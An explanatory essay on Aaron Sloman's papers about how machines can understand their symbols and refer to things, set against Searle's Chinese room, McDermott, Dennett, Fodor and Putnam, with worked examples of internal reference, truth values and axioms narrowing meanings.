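# Aaron Sloman on how machines can understand symbols and refer to things

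## Why was it doubted that machines can mean anything, and how did Sloman recast the question?

Aaron Sloman was a philosopher at the University of Sussex who began turning to artificial intelligence in 1969. By 1971, in *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, he was connecting old philosophical problems about intuition with the practical problem of getting programs to perceive and solve problems. His two papers on meaning came later. *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 1985, is about what it takes for a machine to understand the symbols it uses. "Reference without causal links", presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1986 and published in 1987, is about how symbols can refer to things the machine has never been in contact with.

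Sloman was defending Strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer really understands and does not merely simulate understanding. He had to answer the doubt that a computer understands its symbols any more than a filing cabinet, his own comparison, understands the information it holds. A payroll program does more than a cabinet, since it looks up "Smith", multiplies hours by a rate and prints a cheque. But a skeptic could still say that "Smith" stands for a particular employee only because the people in the office read it that way. This is called derivative meaning, which a symbol has only because some outside person interprets it. If computers have no other kind, then better programs will not make them understand, because only the people who read the output will understand it.

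### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for this conclusion in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He distinguished Strong AI from "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind. He did not object to weak AI. His example of Strong AI was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, including questions the stories did not explicitly answer. When told that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it.

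Searle then imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching one set of shapes with another and for handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another is background knowledge about such stories, a third is a list of questions, and the shapes he hands back are the answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers look just like a native speaker's. In *Machine Understanding and Data Abstraction in Searle's Chinese Room*, Rapaport (1985) described the rulebook as an algorithm "allegedly for understanding written Chinese". The dispute is over whether following such an algorithm amounts to understanding.

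Searle argues that if Strong AI is true, running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese. The man in the room runs whichever program its defenders choose and still understands no Chinese, so running the program is not enough. The general principle behind this is that syntax, the rules for arranging and exchanging symbols by their shape, does not suffice for semantics, what the symbols mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives this as one of Searle's two key claims, the other being that brains cause minds.

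Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but the Chinese word for "hamburger" would still be a meaningless squiggle to him.

In his reply to these critics, Searle also explained why people readily credit machines with meaning. A hungry person has a mental state that is about something, whatever anybody else thinks. The German sentence "Es regnet" has no mental states, and when we say it means "it is raining", we are describing how German speakers use it. Searle argued that computers and thermostats are like the sentence. People build them for human purposes, describe them in terms of those purposes, and then mistake the description for a discovery about the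 machine.

Searle still accepted that a machine could think. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) repeated that humans are biological machines and that, for all anyone knows, silicon chips or vacuum tubes might also support thought. He required that such a machine have causal powers equal to the brain's, and denied that a program by itself could guarantee them.

### The 1983 panel

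Two years before his own paper, Sloman discussed this question at IJCAI with McDermott, William Woods, Brian Cantwell Smith and Patrick Hayes in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols* (1983). In the 1985 paper, Sloman thanks Woods and borrows his phrase "completely accessible" to describe the world inside a computer.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, took a line that makes a useful contrast with Sloman's. McDermott granted that a robot contains nothing that could "connect" a symbol to a thing. He even counted it a great intellectual achievement of computer science to have shown that a device can manipulate symbols correctly without knowing what they mean. A robot, on his account, is a formal system with sensors at one end and effectors (motors, arms, legs) at the other. Its symbols have an interpretation in the mathematician's sense, an assignment of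 real things and states of affairs to symbols, and the interpretation is a good one when the robot meets three conditions under it:

- the sensors usually put true symbol structures into the system;
- the system tends to infer true structures from true ones;
- the effectors tend to carry out the actions that the interpretation assigns to their instructions.

In Sloman's example, a car approaches, the robot's sensors enter (CAR-COMING), the system infers (SHOULD-DO (JUMP)), and the robot jumps. The symbols have infinitely many other interpretations. One takes (CAR-COMING) to mean that rice pudding is present, but it can be ruled out because the sensors would then be hopelessly faulty.

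This explains how a formal system can deal successfully with the real world, but it puts the interpretation outside the robot's head, where it plays no part in how the robot works. McDermott said so and thought it futile to ask for more. He argued that if the robot had access to something that contained the meanings of its symbols, either that thing would be another formal system, and so would not contain meanings, or the robot would be a mystical entity and no longer a computer. People feel that they are directly acquainted with, say, the president, in a way that goes beyond manipulating symbols about him. McDermott thought this feeling was an illusion, because people learn about a person gradually and there is no point at which acquaintance begins.

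Searle could have accepted most of this description, because a meaning that exists only as an analyst's tool looks very much like derivative meaning. Sloman wanted to show that the machine itself attaches meanings to its symbols, which was more than McDermott thought worth asking for.

### Which Strong AI did Searle attack?

Sloman first answered Searle in 1980, in a short commentary with his Sussex colleague Monica Croucher. They agreed that shuffling symbols in the room did not amount to understanding, and added that no AI program of the day understood anything either, in the ordinary sense of the word. But they explained this differently from Searle, saying that the room lacked the right connections to a larger system of beliefs, motives and decisions. Reading a sentence normally changes what a person remembers and plans, and sometimes what the person likes or fears. None of this happens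 in the room. If a message in Chinese says that the man's house is on fire, he can process it correctly, but it won't make him run home. Sloman and Croucher accepted Searle's emphasis on causal powers, but they meant the powers of computational processes, not of brain cells.

One objection is that Searle could carry out the program for the larger system too, including its beliefs and motives. Sloman and Croucher accepted that if he did so faithfully, a second set of mental processes would take place without his knowing about them. His ignorance would not show that they were absent, just as failing to find thoughts in a complete account of another person's neurons would not show that the person had none. Searle replied that he had never assumed a hidden second mind to be impossible, only that nobody understands Chinese without knowing what any Chinese words mean. He applied this to every subsystem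 his critics might place inside him.

By 1985 Sloman had a more precise diagnosis. In a companion paper, he argued that Searle had attacked "strong strong" AI, while most of his opponents were defending a different thesis under the same name, "weak strong" AI. Strong strong AI is the claim that the mere occurrence of certain patterns of process is enough for mental states. Weak strong AI adds that something must produce the patterns in the right sort of way. If wind blew leaves around a courtyard, and for one minute their positions happened to match, step for step, the states of a computer answering questions, the strong strong thesis would imply that a mind existed there for that minute. The weak strong thesis would not, because nothing made each state follow from the one before, and the next gust would have ended the match. Sloman thought the strong strong thesis extreme and implausible.

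How much does the distinction achieve? Searle had indeed defined his target in the extreme way. Strong AI, he told his critics, holds that there is nothing to having a mind beyond running the right program, so that water pipes or toilet paper would do as well as neurons. Against that thesis Sloman simply lets him win. Others have since found a similar division useful: Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, separates what he calls "AI proper" from the further doctrine that identifies minds with programs. (The label itself has drifted. *Weak Strong AI*, a later paper on a different reply to Searle, uses it for the claim that there are some cases of understanding a computer can achieve.)

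Unlike a gust of wind, the man in the room follows the rules on purpose, and each step happens because the one before it did. If the weak strong thesis is to escape the thought experiment, Sloman has to say what is wrong with producing the process this way. His objection is about reliability. When people treat something as having a mind, as a friend, an enemy or a colleague, they count on it to behave coherently. A process that depends on a human clerk carrying out millions of steps at great speed is unreliable, because tiredness, boredom, "cussedness" or a mistake could disrupt it at any moment. Sloman says that this supports Searle's claim that mentality needs machinery with the right causal powers, but not Searle's other conclusions.

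The reliability argument only partly answers Searle. He can stipulate a clerk who never tires or makes a mistake, and the clerk will still know no Chinese. Sloman then needs his older answer, that the clerk is the wrong place to look for understanding. But he also uses the reliability argument to move the discussion from whether a system has run a certain program to how its behaviour comes about.

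### The lookup table and the design stance

A second imaginary machine illustrates the point better than the tired clerk. Suppose a programmer guesses every question anyone will ask and stores a suitable answer to each. The machine only looks up the question in a table and prints the stored answer. It passes every test, and nobody could tell it from someone who understands the questions by behaviour alone.

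Sloman's case rests on the limits of testing, not on a feeling that this would be cheating. Any set of tests that people actually carry out is finite, but a person who understands a subject could also have dealt with indefinitely many questions that nobody asked. In philosophers' terms, countless counterfactual conditionals ("if you had asked this instead, she would have answered sensibly") are true of the person and false of the table. A perfect record therefore does not assure us about the next answer unless we know how the earlier ones were produced. Sloman saw the same weakness, to a lesser degree, in less rigid programs, and called it painfully evident in the AI of his day.

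A critic might enlarge the table until it covers every possible conversation up to some length. Nobody will build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of just twenty words, which is roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. But in principle the table would pass every test within its limits, and the complaint about nasty surprises would be much weaker. Sloman would then have to rely on a separate claim he also makes, which is stronger than a warning about finite tests. He says that words like "understand" do not refer to behaviour, and that how the behaviour comes about is part of what they are used to say. Many people find this plausible.

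The lookup table is also why Sloman disagrees with the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take what Dennett called the intentional stance towards a system is to predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For example, someone who plays chess against a computer does well to assume that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett held that the stance is justified wherever it makes behaviour easier to predict or explain. Sloman thought it risky to rely on behaviour alone, because the lookup table would meet Dennett's test until it failed. He instead used Dennett's design stance, which means judging a system by how it is built to work. For Sloman, a machine must produce suitable behaviour and also meet the design requirements for understanding.

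Sloman agrees with Searle that behaviour is not enough for understanding and that the machinery matters, but he denies that this shows computers have the wrong machinery. Whether they do depends on what understanding requires. The main part of the 1985 paper is his own list of requirements, which has no sharp line between systems that understand and systems that do not.

Searle already had an objection to this move in 1980. He said that functions are always relative to an observer, so a heart or a thermostat has a function only for someone who looks at it with purposes in mind. If so, judging a machine by its design means judging it by its designers' intentions, and its meanings remain derivative. Sloman's best reply is that many of the facts he relies on are causal. A particular pattern of bits makes the processor fetch the contents of a particular memory location, and would still do so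 if every programmer forgot what the pattern was for. Searle would grant the causal fact but deny that it amounts to meaning. He insisted that such questions be settled from the first-person point of view, by asking what the symbols mean to the one who handles them.

Searle also liked to point out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Sloman thought the comparison supported the opposite conclusion. A simulated tornado cannot do to people what a real one does, but people can deal with a robot as they deal with one another. It may obey them, answer their questions or teach them something. Sloman said that anyone who still finds something missing should describe it precisely, and he refused to discuss appeals to mystery or to unanalysable mental stuff. That is a fair demand to make of Searle, who admitted that he did not know how brains produce mental phenomena, but it also obliges Sloman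 to describe precisely what is present in the robot.

### The semantic linkage problem

Above all, the symbols a machine uses must be about something for the machine itself. Sloman asks how a person or a machine can take one thing as referring to another, and calls this the semantic linkage problem. He found that it came up throughout recent analytical philosophy, but that formal semanticists ignored it and linguists and psychologists hardly touched it.

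AI programs for understanding language typically translated each sentence into an internal notation and worked on that, which passed over the question of whether the machine understood the notation. A sentence about Mary giving John a book might become a structure that records a transfer of possession, with slots for the giver, the receiver and the object. This is useful because different sentences with the same content can end up as the same structure. But if the machine does not understand the structure, it understands the sentence hardly better than a filing cabinet would. If understanding the structure means translating it into another notation, the same question arises about that notation, and so on without end. For the machine to understand anything, the translating has to stop at symbols that mean something to it without further translation. Sloman doubted that the story programs of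 his time had got that far. They printed sentences about parties and passionate murders, but he found it implausible that they could think about either.

The regress seems hard to stop. To use a symbol to refer to an object, the user seems to need some other way of picking out the object, such as attending to it or thinking of it. If that other way is another symbol, the regress continues. If it is direct causal contact with the object, it can't explain how people refer to most of what they talk about, which may be far away, long dead or imaginary.

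McDermott had faced much the same choice on the panel, between yet another formal system and something mystical, and had responded by leaving meaning outside the machine. Sloman looked for a case in which the link needs neither a further translation nor any mystery, and found one where O is part of U. A computer's symbol may stand for a location in its own memory, an action it can perform, or a pattern it can test for, and the link can then be a fairly simple causal relation inside the machine. He conjectured that more sophisticated kinds of meaning, including reference to the outside world, are possible only on the basis of this internal kind.

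## What must a machine do to understand its own symbols?

Understanding a language takes much more than having symbols for memory locations. A person who understands English can also count, draw conclusions, notice mistakes, make plans and pick up new words. Sloman thought that "understanding" names a cluster of such capabilities, and that different people, animals and machines have different parts of it. Anyone who asks which parts are necessary for "real" understanding expects more precision than an ordinary word has. So he listed thirteen conditions that typical cases of understanding meet, rather than defining the word, and asked how many of them a machine could meet.

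The conditions describe a user U that has a language L for dealing with a world W. The language can be any system of symbols, including maps and computer programs. The world can be inside the user, and may even consist of the lists and arrays of a virtual machine, which is a machine made of abstract structures that runs on a lower-level machine. U does not need purposes to use a symbol, just as a plant does not need them to use water in photosynthesis.

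Sloman argued that people must have internal symbols for storing information, reasoning and planning before they can use an external language. He did not think that language is mainly for talking to others, so he put communication last on his list and set it aside.

| Condition | How far machines met it in 1985, according to Sloman |
|---|---|
| 1. L has complex symbols, built from simple ones by rules | Ordinary computers did, though machine code has very simple rules |
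| 2. U associates symbols with objects, properties, relations and actions | Ordinary computers did, for things inside the machine |
| 3. Some of the objects are abstract, such as numbers | Ordinary computers did |
| 4. The meaning of a complex symbol depends on its parts and structure | Ordinary computers did |
| 5. U can examine, compare and change the symbols themselves | Ordinary computers did |
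| 6. Some symbols express conditions ("if") | Ordinary computers had conditional commands, but the simplest languages had no conditional assertions |
| 7. U can tell true formulas from false ones by examining W | Ordinary computers did, for their own internal states |
| 8. U can find and correct errors in what it has stored | Some AI programs did something like this, in vision and in carrying out plans |
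| 9. U can use the same symbol to ask, command or assert | Ordinary computers could ask and command, and some AI systems went further |
| 10. U can infer new formulas from old ones | AI programs did, in a restricted and mostly uncreative way |
| 11. U can extend L | Many computer languages allowed it, but deep concept formation was still some way off |
| 12. U can use L for goals and for hypothetical possibilities | AI planning programs did in simple cases, but no machine had desires of its own |
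| 13. Individuals can use L to communicate | Sloman left this out of the discussion |

To illustrate the ninth condition, suppose a program holds a formula meaning "the box is empty". It can store the formula as an assertion, look it up as a question, or try to make it true as a goal. The formula is the same each time, and its role depends on what the program does with it. Machine codes usually had no way to express "make this true", but AI planning programs had shown how to do it in simple cases.

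Sloman admitted that a list like this seems to beg the question, because each entry describes the machine as though he had already shown that it uses symbols. He answered that his case rests on how many of these descriptions fit the machine. Hardly any fit a filing cabinet. The argument is therefore cumulative and can survive the loss of a few entries. It is more vulnerable to a critic like Searle, who thinks all the entries make the same mistake.

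### How an address can refer to something

Sloman gave rough formulas for the simplest kinds of meaning:

- S refers to O for U if S makes U's activities relate to or involve O.
- S denotes an action A to U if S makes U do A.
- S refers to a number for U if S belongs to a class of symbols that U handles in the ways typical of counting, adding and so on.
- S means to U that P is the case if, in certain contexts, S causes U to do certain things only when P is the case.

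Here is a small invented program to apply them to. The machine uses only the left-hand side, and the English is for the reader.

```
1   TEST 40     check whether location 40 holds zero
2   JUMPZ 5     if it does, go to instruction 5
3   DEC 40      subtract one from the number in location 40
4   JUMP 1      go back to instruction 1
5   HALT        stop
```

If location 40 holds the number 3, the machine subtracts one three times and stops. The symbol "40" refers to a memory location, because it makes the machine test and change that location and no other. DEC and HALT are commands. The meaning of "DEC 40" depends on its parts, since "DEC 41" would make the machine subtract one from a different location. The first two instructions together work as a question, because what the machine does next depends on whether location 40 holds zero.

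The pattern stored in location 40 works as a number because the machine uses it to count its own repetitions. Sloman thought this was very close to the core of what a young child understands by number words, which are at first just a memorised sequence that the child uses in counting.

If the programmer used location 40 for the number of employees who have not been paid yet, that part of the meaning is still derivative, because none of the five instructions has anything to do with employees. Sloman claimed only that an ordinary computer attaches a primitive kind of meaning to symbols for its own locations, patterns and actions, and for numbers. He thought this was enough to show that not all the meaning in a computer comes from the people who read its output.

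The formula for reference is too broad as it stands. When the machine carries out "DEC 40", its activities also involve the power supply and wiring, but "40" does not refer to those. Theories that explain meaning by causes generally have this kind of problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental symbol for dogs that a blow to the head might also set off, though the symbol does not mean that. The thing causes the symbol in that example, whereas the symbol leads to the thing in Sloman's formula, but both accounts have to pick out one item from the many in a causal chain.

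Part of the answer is that replacing 40 with 41 changes which location the machine uses without changing the power supply. But it also changes which wires carry the signal. To rule out the wires, Sloman could say that their function is to reach the location. The encyclopedia mentions function as one of the repairs causal theorists have tried. Searle would reply, as he did about hearts and thermostats, that things have functions only for an observer.

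### Why "true" and "false" are hard to tell apart

Sloman found a more surprising gap in his own account. Computers record the result of a test as 1 or 0. The manual defines 1 as "true" and 0 as "false", but these meanings could have been swapped. The table shows an operation that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, which programmers call "and".

| Inputs | Output | If 1 is "true" | If 1 is "false" |
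|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |

In the last column, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, which is how "or" works. The machine has not changed. Someone who swaps the two values throughout also has to read "or" as "and" and "if" as "unless" to keep the interpretation consistent.

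The five-line program has the same problem. Suppose its test gives 1 when location 40 holds zero. We can read 1 as "true", in answer to whether the location holds zero, or as "false", in answer to whether it holds something other than zero. The machine jumps to instruction 5 either way. So an ordinary computer can examine its memory and assign one of two values, but this is not yet enough to make one of them mean "true".

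Storing sentences does not help, because a machine can store false ones as well as true ones. A language such as Prolog, in which programs derive conclusions from stored facts and rules, does not help either. Sloman pointed out that proofs have the same duality, so a successful derivation need not be a sign of truth. Someone who has swapped true and false can read a derivation that carries truth from the premises to the conclusion as one that carries falsity.

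Sloman suggested ways the machine could break the symmetry. It might check what it has stored and discard whatever fails, which he called an elementary form of self-consciousness. "True" would then be associated with the capacity to survive thorough checking, though the checking may itself contain mistakes. The machine might also follow what he called a redundancy convention, by which storing a formula marks it as true. It would then need no separate label for "true", just as people usually say "it's raining" and not "it's true that it's raining".

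The third suggestion, which Sloman thought went deeper, connects beliefs with desires. True beliefs are the ones that generally let a machine get what it wants by planning rationally. A robot that wants to recharge and believes that the charger is in the kitchen will go there. If the belief is true, the robot will probably recharge. Sloman added that a true belief can still lead to a disastrous plan when the machine combines it with a false one, and that satisfying one desire can defeat a more important one.

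The other two suggestions seem to depend on this one. A machine could store rejected formulas as easily as accepted ones, so being stored marks a formula as true only if the machine relies on it when it acts. The same goes for surviving a check. If desires ultimately separate truth from falsity, a machine without them only partly grasps the difference, and the computers of 1985 meet the seventh condition less fully than the list implies.

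### Why information has to matter to the machine

Sloman also argued that a machine that only stores information, derives consequences and executes instructions lacks a major part of human understanding, because what people understand matters to them. For information to matter to a machine, the machine would need its own desires, preferences, likes and dislikes. Sloman said that existing computers had none.

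Sloman proposed that such a machine would need motive generators, which create or change goals, and motive comparators, which choose between conflicting goals. To be fully flexible, it would also have to be able to acquire new generators and comparators. For example, someone who takes up gardening acquires something that keeps producing new wishes, about weeds in May and frost in October.

According to Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, people have many independent sources of motivation, so what they do cannot all be derived from one top-level goal. Motives also interfere with one another. In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), Sloman and Croucher traced emotions partly to such interference, as when something triggers a motive generator and disturbs processes that other motives had started.

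Sloman argued that it becomes hard to call a machine's desires its programmer's once they have grown out of the machine's own experience, perhaps over many years. A critic can reply that the programmer still wrote the first generators of those desires. But people did not choose the hunger and curiosity they were born with, and these are still their own. I think this part of Sloman's case is strong, though it shows only whose desires they would be, not that the machine would feel anything when it acted on them.

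Sloman thought a machine without motives could understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", but that nobody should trust it with work that needs creativity and drive, such as running a large company or minding children. He preferred to spell out how machines with and without motives differ, rather than argue over which of them should be said to "understand".

### Is it still only syntax?

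Searle's supporters can accept every causal fact in the five-line example and still deny that it involves any meaning. In *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* (1994), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described computation as the manipulation of symbols on the basis of their shapes. The processor fits that description, since its circuits respond to the shape of the pattern for "40" and a location changes. Searle's supporters can therefore ask why this counts as reference, when a key that opens only one lock does not refer to that lock.

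Sloman can reply that syntax concerns how symbols combine with one another, while the link between "40" and location 40 connects a symbol to something else. A key also does only one thing, whereas the machine can test the location, change it, copy it or make its next step depend on it, and can build new addresses by adding to old ones. That answers the comparison with the key fairly well. It is less clear that it answers Harnad's description, because what the machine finds in location 40 is just another pattern, which it again handles by shape.

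Rapaport (2017), in *Semantics as Syntax*, accepts the critic's description but denies that it is a problem. He holds that suitable, purely syntactic symbol manipulation is enough for a computer to understand natural language. Sloman instead relies on what the symbols cause. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence*, Sloman (1996) said that the mathematical notion of computation is too general to explain the mind, since many computations are only abstract structures in which nothing happens. His claim is about working machines, so he would not expect syntax to produce meaning if "syntax" means a pattern on paper.

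Searle's Chinese room example works so well because the symbols are about restaurants, which the man cannot reach from inside the room. Suppose instead that some symbols are about the room itself, so that he always goes to the third shelf when he sees one Chinese character and empties the tray there when he sees another. He will soon know which character means the third shelf, even though he still has no idea which one means "hamburger". The example is therefore much less convincing against internal reference, which is all that Sloman claims for simple computers.

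Searle could answer that the man learns about the shelf because he already has a mind and understands the English rules. Margaret Boden, a philosopher whom Sloman thanked in the 1985 paper, used this fact against Searle in her "English Reply". *Weak Strong AI* explains her point that there is understanding in the room, since the man has to recognise the symbols and read the rulebook. But a processor does not read its instructions as the man reads English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Boden stressed that the man, unlike the processor, is a conscious agent. So the man's knowledge of the shelf cannot prove that a processor has any such knowledge. It does show that Searle's example gives little reason to deny internal meaning to a machine, but the case that a machine has internal meaning still depends on accepting Sloman's causal formulas.

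### What could be missing?

Sloman answered Searle's point about simulated tornadoes by saying that people can deal with a robot as they deal with one another. This answer depends on his view of mental words. He thought these words get their meaning from a network of connected principles, much as a theory's terms get theirs from its axioms. If enough of the principles are true of what happens in a machine, the machine is an example of what the words describe, at least in part.

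Sloman also asked whether mental processes might be like calculation. A computer that simulates adding two numbers in full detail has added them, and a program that simulates a chess player is a real opponent. But a flight simulator cannot take anyone anywhere. The answer therefore depends on which mental processes are like chess and which are like flying. Answering questions, drawing conclusions and making plans seem to be like chess, but it is much harder to say whether pain is.

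Sloman's challenge to describe exactly what is missing is less convincing here. It works well against someone who says that a machine cannot really plan, because planning has parts we can list and look for. But a person may be unable to describe the taste of coffee to someone who has never had any, and that does not show that the taste is nothing. Although Sloman can fairly refuse to build a theory on something nobody can describe, he cannot conclude that it does not exist.

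### Is the last question an ethical one?

Sloman expected that even after hearing in full detail how a machine resembles a human being and how it differs, people would point inwards at their own pain and ask whether the machine really has *this*. He compared them to someone before Einstein who points at a spot in the air and asks whether his finger will be in *this* place in five minutes. The question sounds clear, but places have no lasting identity of their own. There are only relations between things, so the answer depends on which things one measures from. Sloman thought that "this experience" misleads people in the same way. He concluded that the remaining question is ethical and calls for a practical decision about how to treat the machines, "if they leave us any choice".

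Once people know which of the thirteen conditions a machine meets, and how reliably, they know what they can trust it to do. It is then plausible, as Sloman said in his abstract, that whether to call this "understanding" is mostly a matter of words.

It does not follow so easily for pain, because the comparison with places assumes that an experience is only a network of relations, which Searle's side denies. Vagueness does not make a question ethical either. The line between a hill and a mountain is vague, but where to draw it is not a moral question. The question about machines is ethical because people think that causing pain is wrong, so they would want to know whether a machine feels pain before deciding how to treat it. Sloman could answer that once the full description is in, there is nothing more to know and only the decision is left. His list of conditions cannot show that he is right,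 because it covers what a machine must be able to do with symbols and does not include feeling pain.

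## How can symbols refer to things the machine has never been in contact with?

When a symbol stands for a memory location, the machine can check what is there. A useful robot also has to think about things it cannot check, such as what will happen next week. In the 1985 paper, Sloman asked how a system could describe a world it cannot access directly, when it has too little evidence to ever completely verify or falsify its beliefs. He compared this system to scientists who study things nobody can observe. Scientists can refer to such things because a theory can give meaning to its own terms, and Sloman thought a machine could refer to things in the same way.

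### Giving words meaning through axioms

An explicit definition gives the meaning of a new word in words people already know. An implicit definition adds the new word to the language undefined, along with axioms that contain it. The axioms give the word a partial meaning by ruling out some interpretations.

Sloman's first example is Euclidean geometry. One of its axioms is that exactly one line passes through any two points. Suppose someone takes "point" to mean a town and "line" to mean a railway. The axiom rules out this interpretation if some pair of towns has no railway between them. An interpretation that makes all the axioms true is called a model of them, and adding an axiom usually reduces the number of models. Sloman added that the machine needs procedures for drawing inferences, because axioms it stored but never used would not affect its behaviour.

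A set of axioms rarely has only one model. In plane geometry, "point" can also mean a pair of numbers, and "line" the set of pairs that satisfy an equation such as y = 2x + 1. The axioms are all true under this interpretation, which is why coordinate geometry works. So the axioms determine a great deal about how points and lines are related, but not whether they are places in space or just numbers.

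The second example is a person blind from birth. Sloman thought that colour words can mean nearly the same to such a person as they do to people who see, because these words are closely connected with others that both understand, such as "surface", "edge", "cover", "stripe" and "harmonise". For example, a blind person can know that a coat of paint covers the colour underneath. The blind person also knows that blood is red and grass is green, so swapping "red" and "green" would make some of the person's beliefs false, even if the connections with words like "surface" stayed the same. The person still doesn't know how red looks, which is consistent with Sloman's claim that the meanings are only nearly the same.

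Sloman's third example is the word "mass". He said physicists cannot define Einstein's concept of mass in Newton's terms. Heating a brick slightly increases its mass in Einstein's physics but not in Newton's. Students learn the new concept by learning the new theory, not by translating the concept into the old one.

Sloman used this against the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an inborn "language of thought", or mentalese, and can learn a new word only by matching it with something they can already express. Sloman replied that a new symbol can become part of mentalese without translation. People can memorise facts in English, for instance, without first translating them. Two people or machines could therefore start with the same mentalese and end up with different ones. This also helps with the regress of translations, since a machine can begin to use a new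 symbol without already having one that means the same.

Fodor could answer with a method from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had shown how to rewrite a theory without its new terms. The rewritten theory says only that *there are* some things related in the ways the theory describes. "Mass" then becomes "the quantity that behaves as the theory describes", which uses only words that were available before the theory. Sloman can reply that nobody learns physics this way. But Ramsey's method shows how little a theory may do to specify which things it describes, and Sloman admitted something similar when he discussed causal links.

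### From axioms to action

Many AI programs contain no axioms. The vision programs of the time often used data structures, such as a list of edges and corners, and procedures for changing them. Sloman suggested that these structures can have meaning in much the same way as axioms if the program also uses them to guide its actions and predict the results. The structures then rule out environments in which the predictions would keep failing, much as axioms rule out models.

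A robot might have a grid of ones and zeros in its memory. It turns away whenever the next square holds a 1, and predicts a bump if it fails to turn. In a room with walls in places that match the grid, the bumps come when predicted. In most other rooms they do not, so the grid cannot be an accurate map of those rooms.

This does not single out one room either. The robot would do just as well in an exact copy of the room, or if a computer fed it signals from a simulated room. Sloman accepted that perception and action, like axioms, may leave more than one possibility.

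### Counting the possible meanings

An invented example, not Sloman's, shows what axioms can and cannot do. A machine has the symbol "below", and the world contains only three boxes, one red, one green and one blue. To give "below" a meaning, we must decide for each ordered pair of boxes whether the first is below the second. There are nine such pairs, counting each box paired with itself, so "below" has 2⁹, or 512, possible meanings.

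| What the machine has | Possible meanings left |
|---|---|
| Only the symbol "below" | 512 |
| An axiom that nothing is below itself | 64 |
| An axiom that, of any two different boxes, exactly one is below the other | 8 |
| An axiom that if x is below y and y is below z, then x is below z | 6 |
| A causal link that fixes which box is lowest | 2 |
| A causal link that fixes which box is in the middle | 1 |

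The first axiom settles three of the nine pairs, which leaves 2⁶ possibilities. The second leaves two possible directions for each of the three pairs of different boxes, or 2³ possibilities. The third removes the two cases in which the boxes go round in a circle. Together, the three axioms define what mathematicians call a strict total order.

The six remaining meanings are the six ways of stacking the boxes. They all have the same structure, because swapping boxes can turn any stack into any other. Any sentence made up only of "below" and logical words, such as "some box has nothing below it", is therefore true of all six or of none, so adding more axioms of this kind cannot narrow down the meanings. An axiom that the green box is lowest would help only if the machine's word for the green box already referred to it.

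Now suppose a sensor connects the machine's term "lowest" to the green box, and another connects "middle" to the red one. The axioms then allow only one order, so "highest" must refer to the blue box, which the machine has never sensed.

The example is easier than real life because we assumed that the world contained only these three boxes. The example also settles only which boxes are below which. If the heavier boxes always happened to be lower down, "heavier than" would fit the same pairs.

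### Why the meanings stay open

Sloman thought that a language makes contact with the world only at scattered points, and often only indirectly. His examples of ideas distantly connected to reality include "atom", "Julius Caesar", "the remote future" and "the interior of the sun". People whose points of contact differ still form much the same general picture of the world. Sloman attributed this to similar ways of drawing inferences, constraints that are probably inborn, and social life. He warned that people's pictures may still differ, and that they may take some time to notice. Designers of machines that talk with people would therefore have to understand what makes people's pictures of the world agree.

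A term with only a partial meaning also leaves some sentences neither clearly true nor clearly false. The American philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973, for example, that nothing settled which of two quantities Newton's word "mass" referred to. One is the same for every observer, as Newton thought mass was. The other grows with speed but gives momentum when multiplied by velocity, as Newton thought mass did. Einstein's theory separated the two, but Newton had no reason to choose between them.

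Sloman said that such meanings may remain open indefinitely, because people can always add new assumptions about the thing they refer to. He saw this in both ordinary and scientific concepts, and thought it unavoidable for anyone who has only partial information from the senses, instruments, hearsay or books. He even expected it in the language a complex machine uses to describe its own internal states, since the machine would not have full access to them.

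### What causal links are needed for

Sloman compared two machines running programs he called P1 and P2. The first machine has television cameras, mechanical arms and a terminal, while the second has only a terminal. P2 is the same as P1 but without the parts that deal with the cameras and arms. The second machine can therefore learn about the world only by being told, whereas the first can also learn by looking.

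Sloman held that P2 can nevertheless think about the same world, like a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen. Palaeontologists similarly talk about animals that nobody has ever seen, so referring to a thing does not require a direct link to it. P2's internal symbols and procedures must still be rich enough to support seeing and acting, although P2 does neither.

P2 does have indirect links, because Sloman counted a conversation as a causal link, like a fossil record. He did think that some such link is necessary for referring to a particular physical object, such as the Tower of London, or to a physical property found in our world, such as magnetism. A thinker with no causal connection to its surroundings could only have what he called "existentially quantified" thoughts, such as "there is a fortress beside a river, and it has ravens". That thought would be equally true of any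 world that contained such a fortress, so the thinker could not be thinking about one particular fortress or world.

Sloman also did not think that links remove all ambiguity. He cited the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who had imagined that some distant part of the universe might exactly duplicate ours. In that case, even a very long description of the Tower of London would fit two buildings. A link to one of them helps, but Sloman thought sceptical arguments would always leave some doubt about what people had been in touch with.

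In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam described a machine that converses as well as a person but has no sense organs. Real apples have indirectly affected its use of the word "apple", through the people who wrote the program. Putnam thought this link much too weak for reference, because the machine would go on chatting about apples in the same way even if they all ceased to exist.

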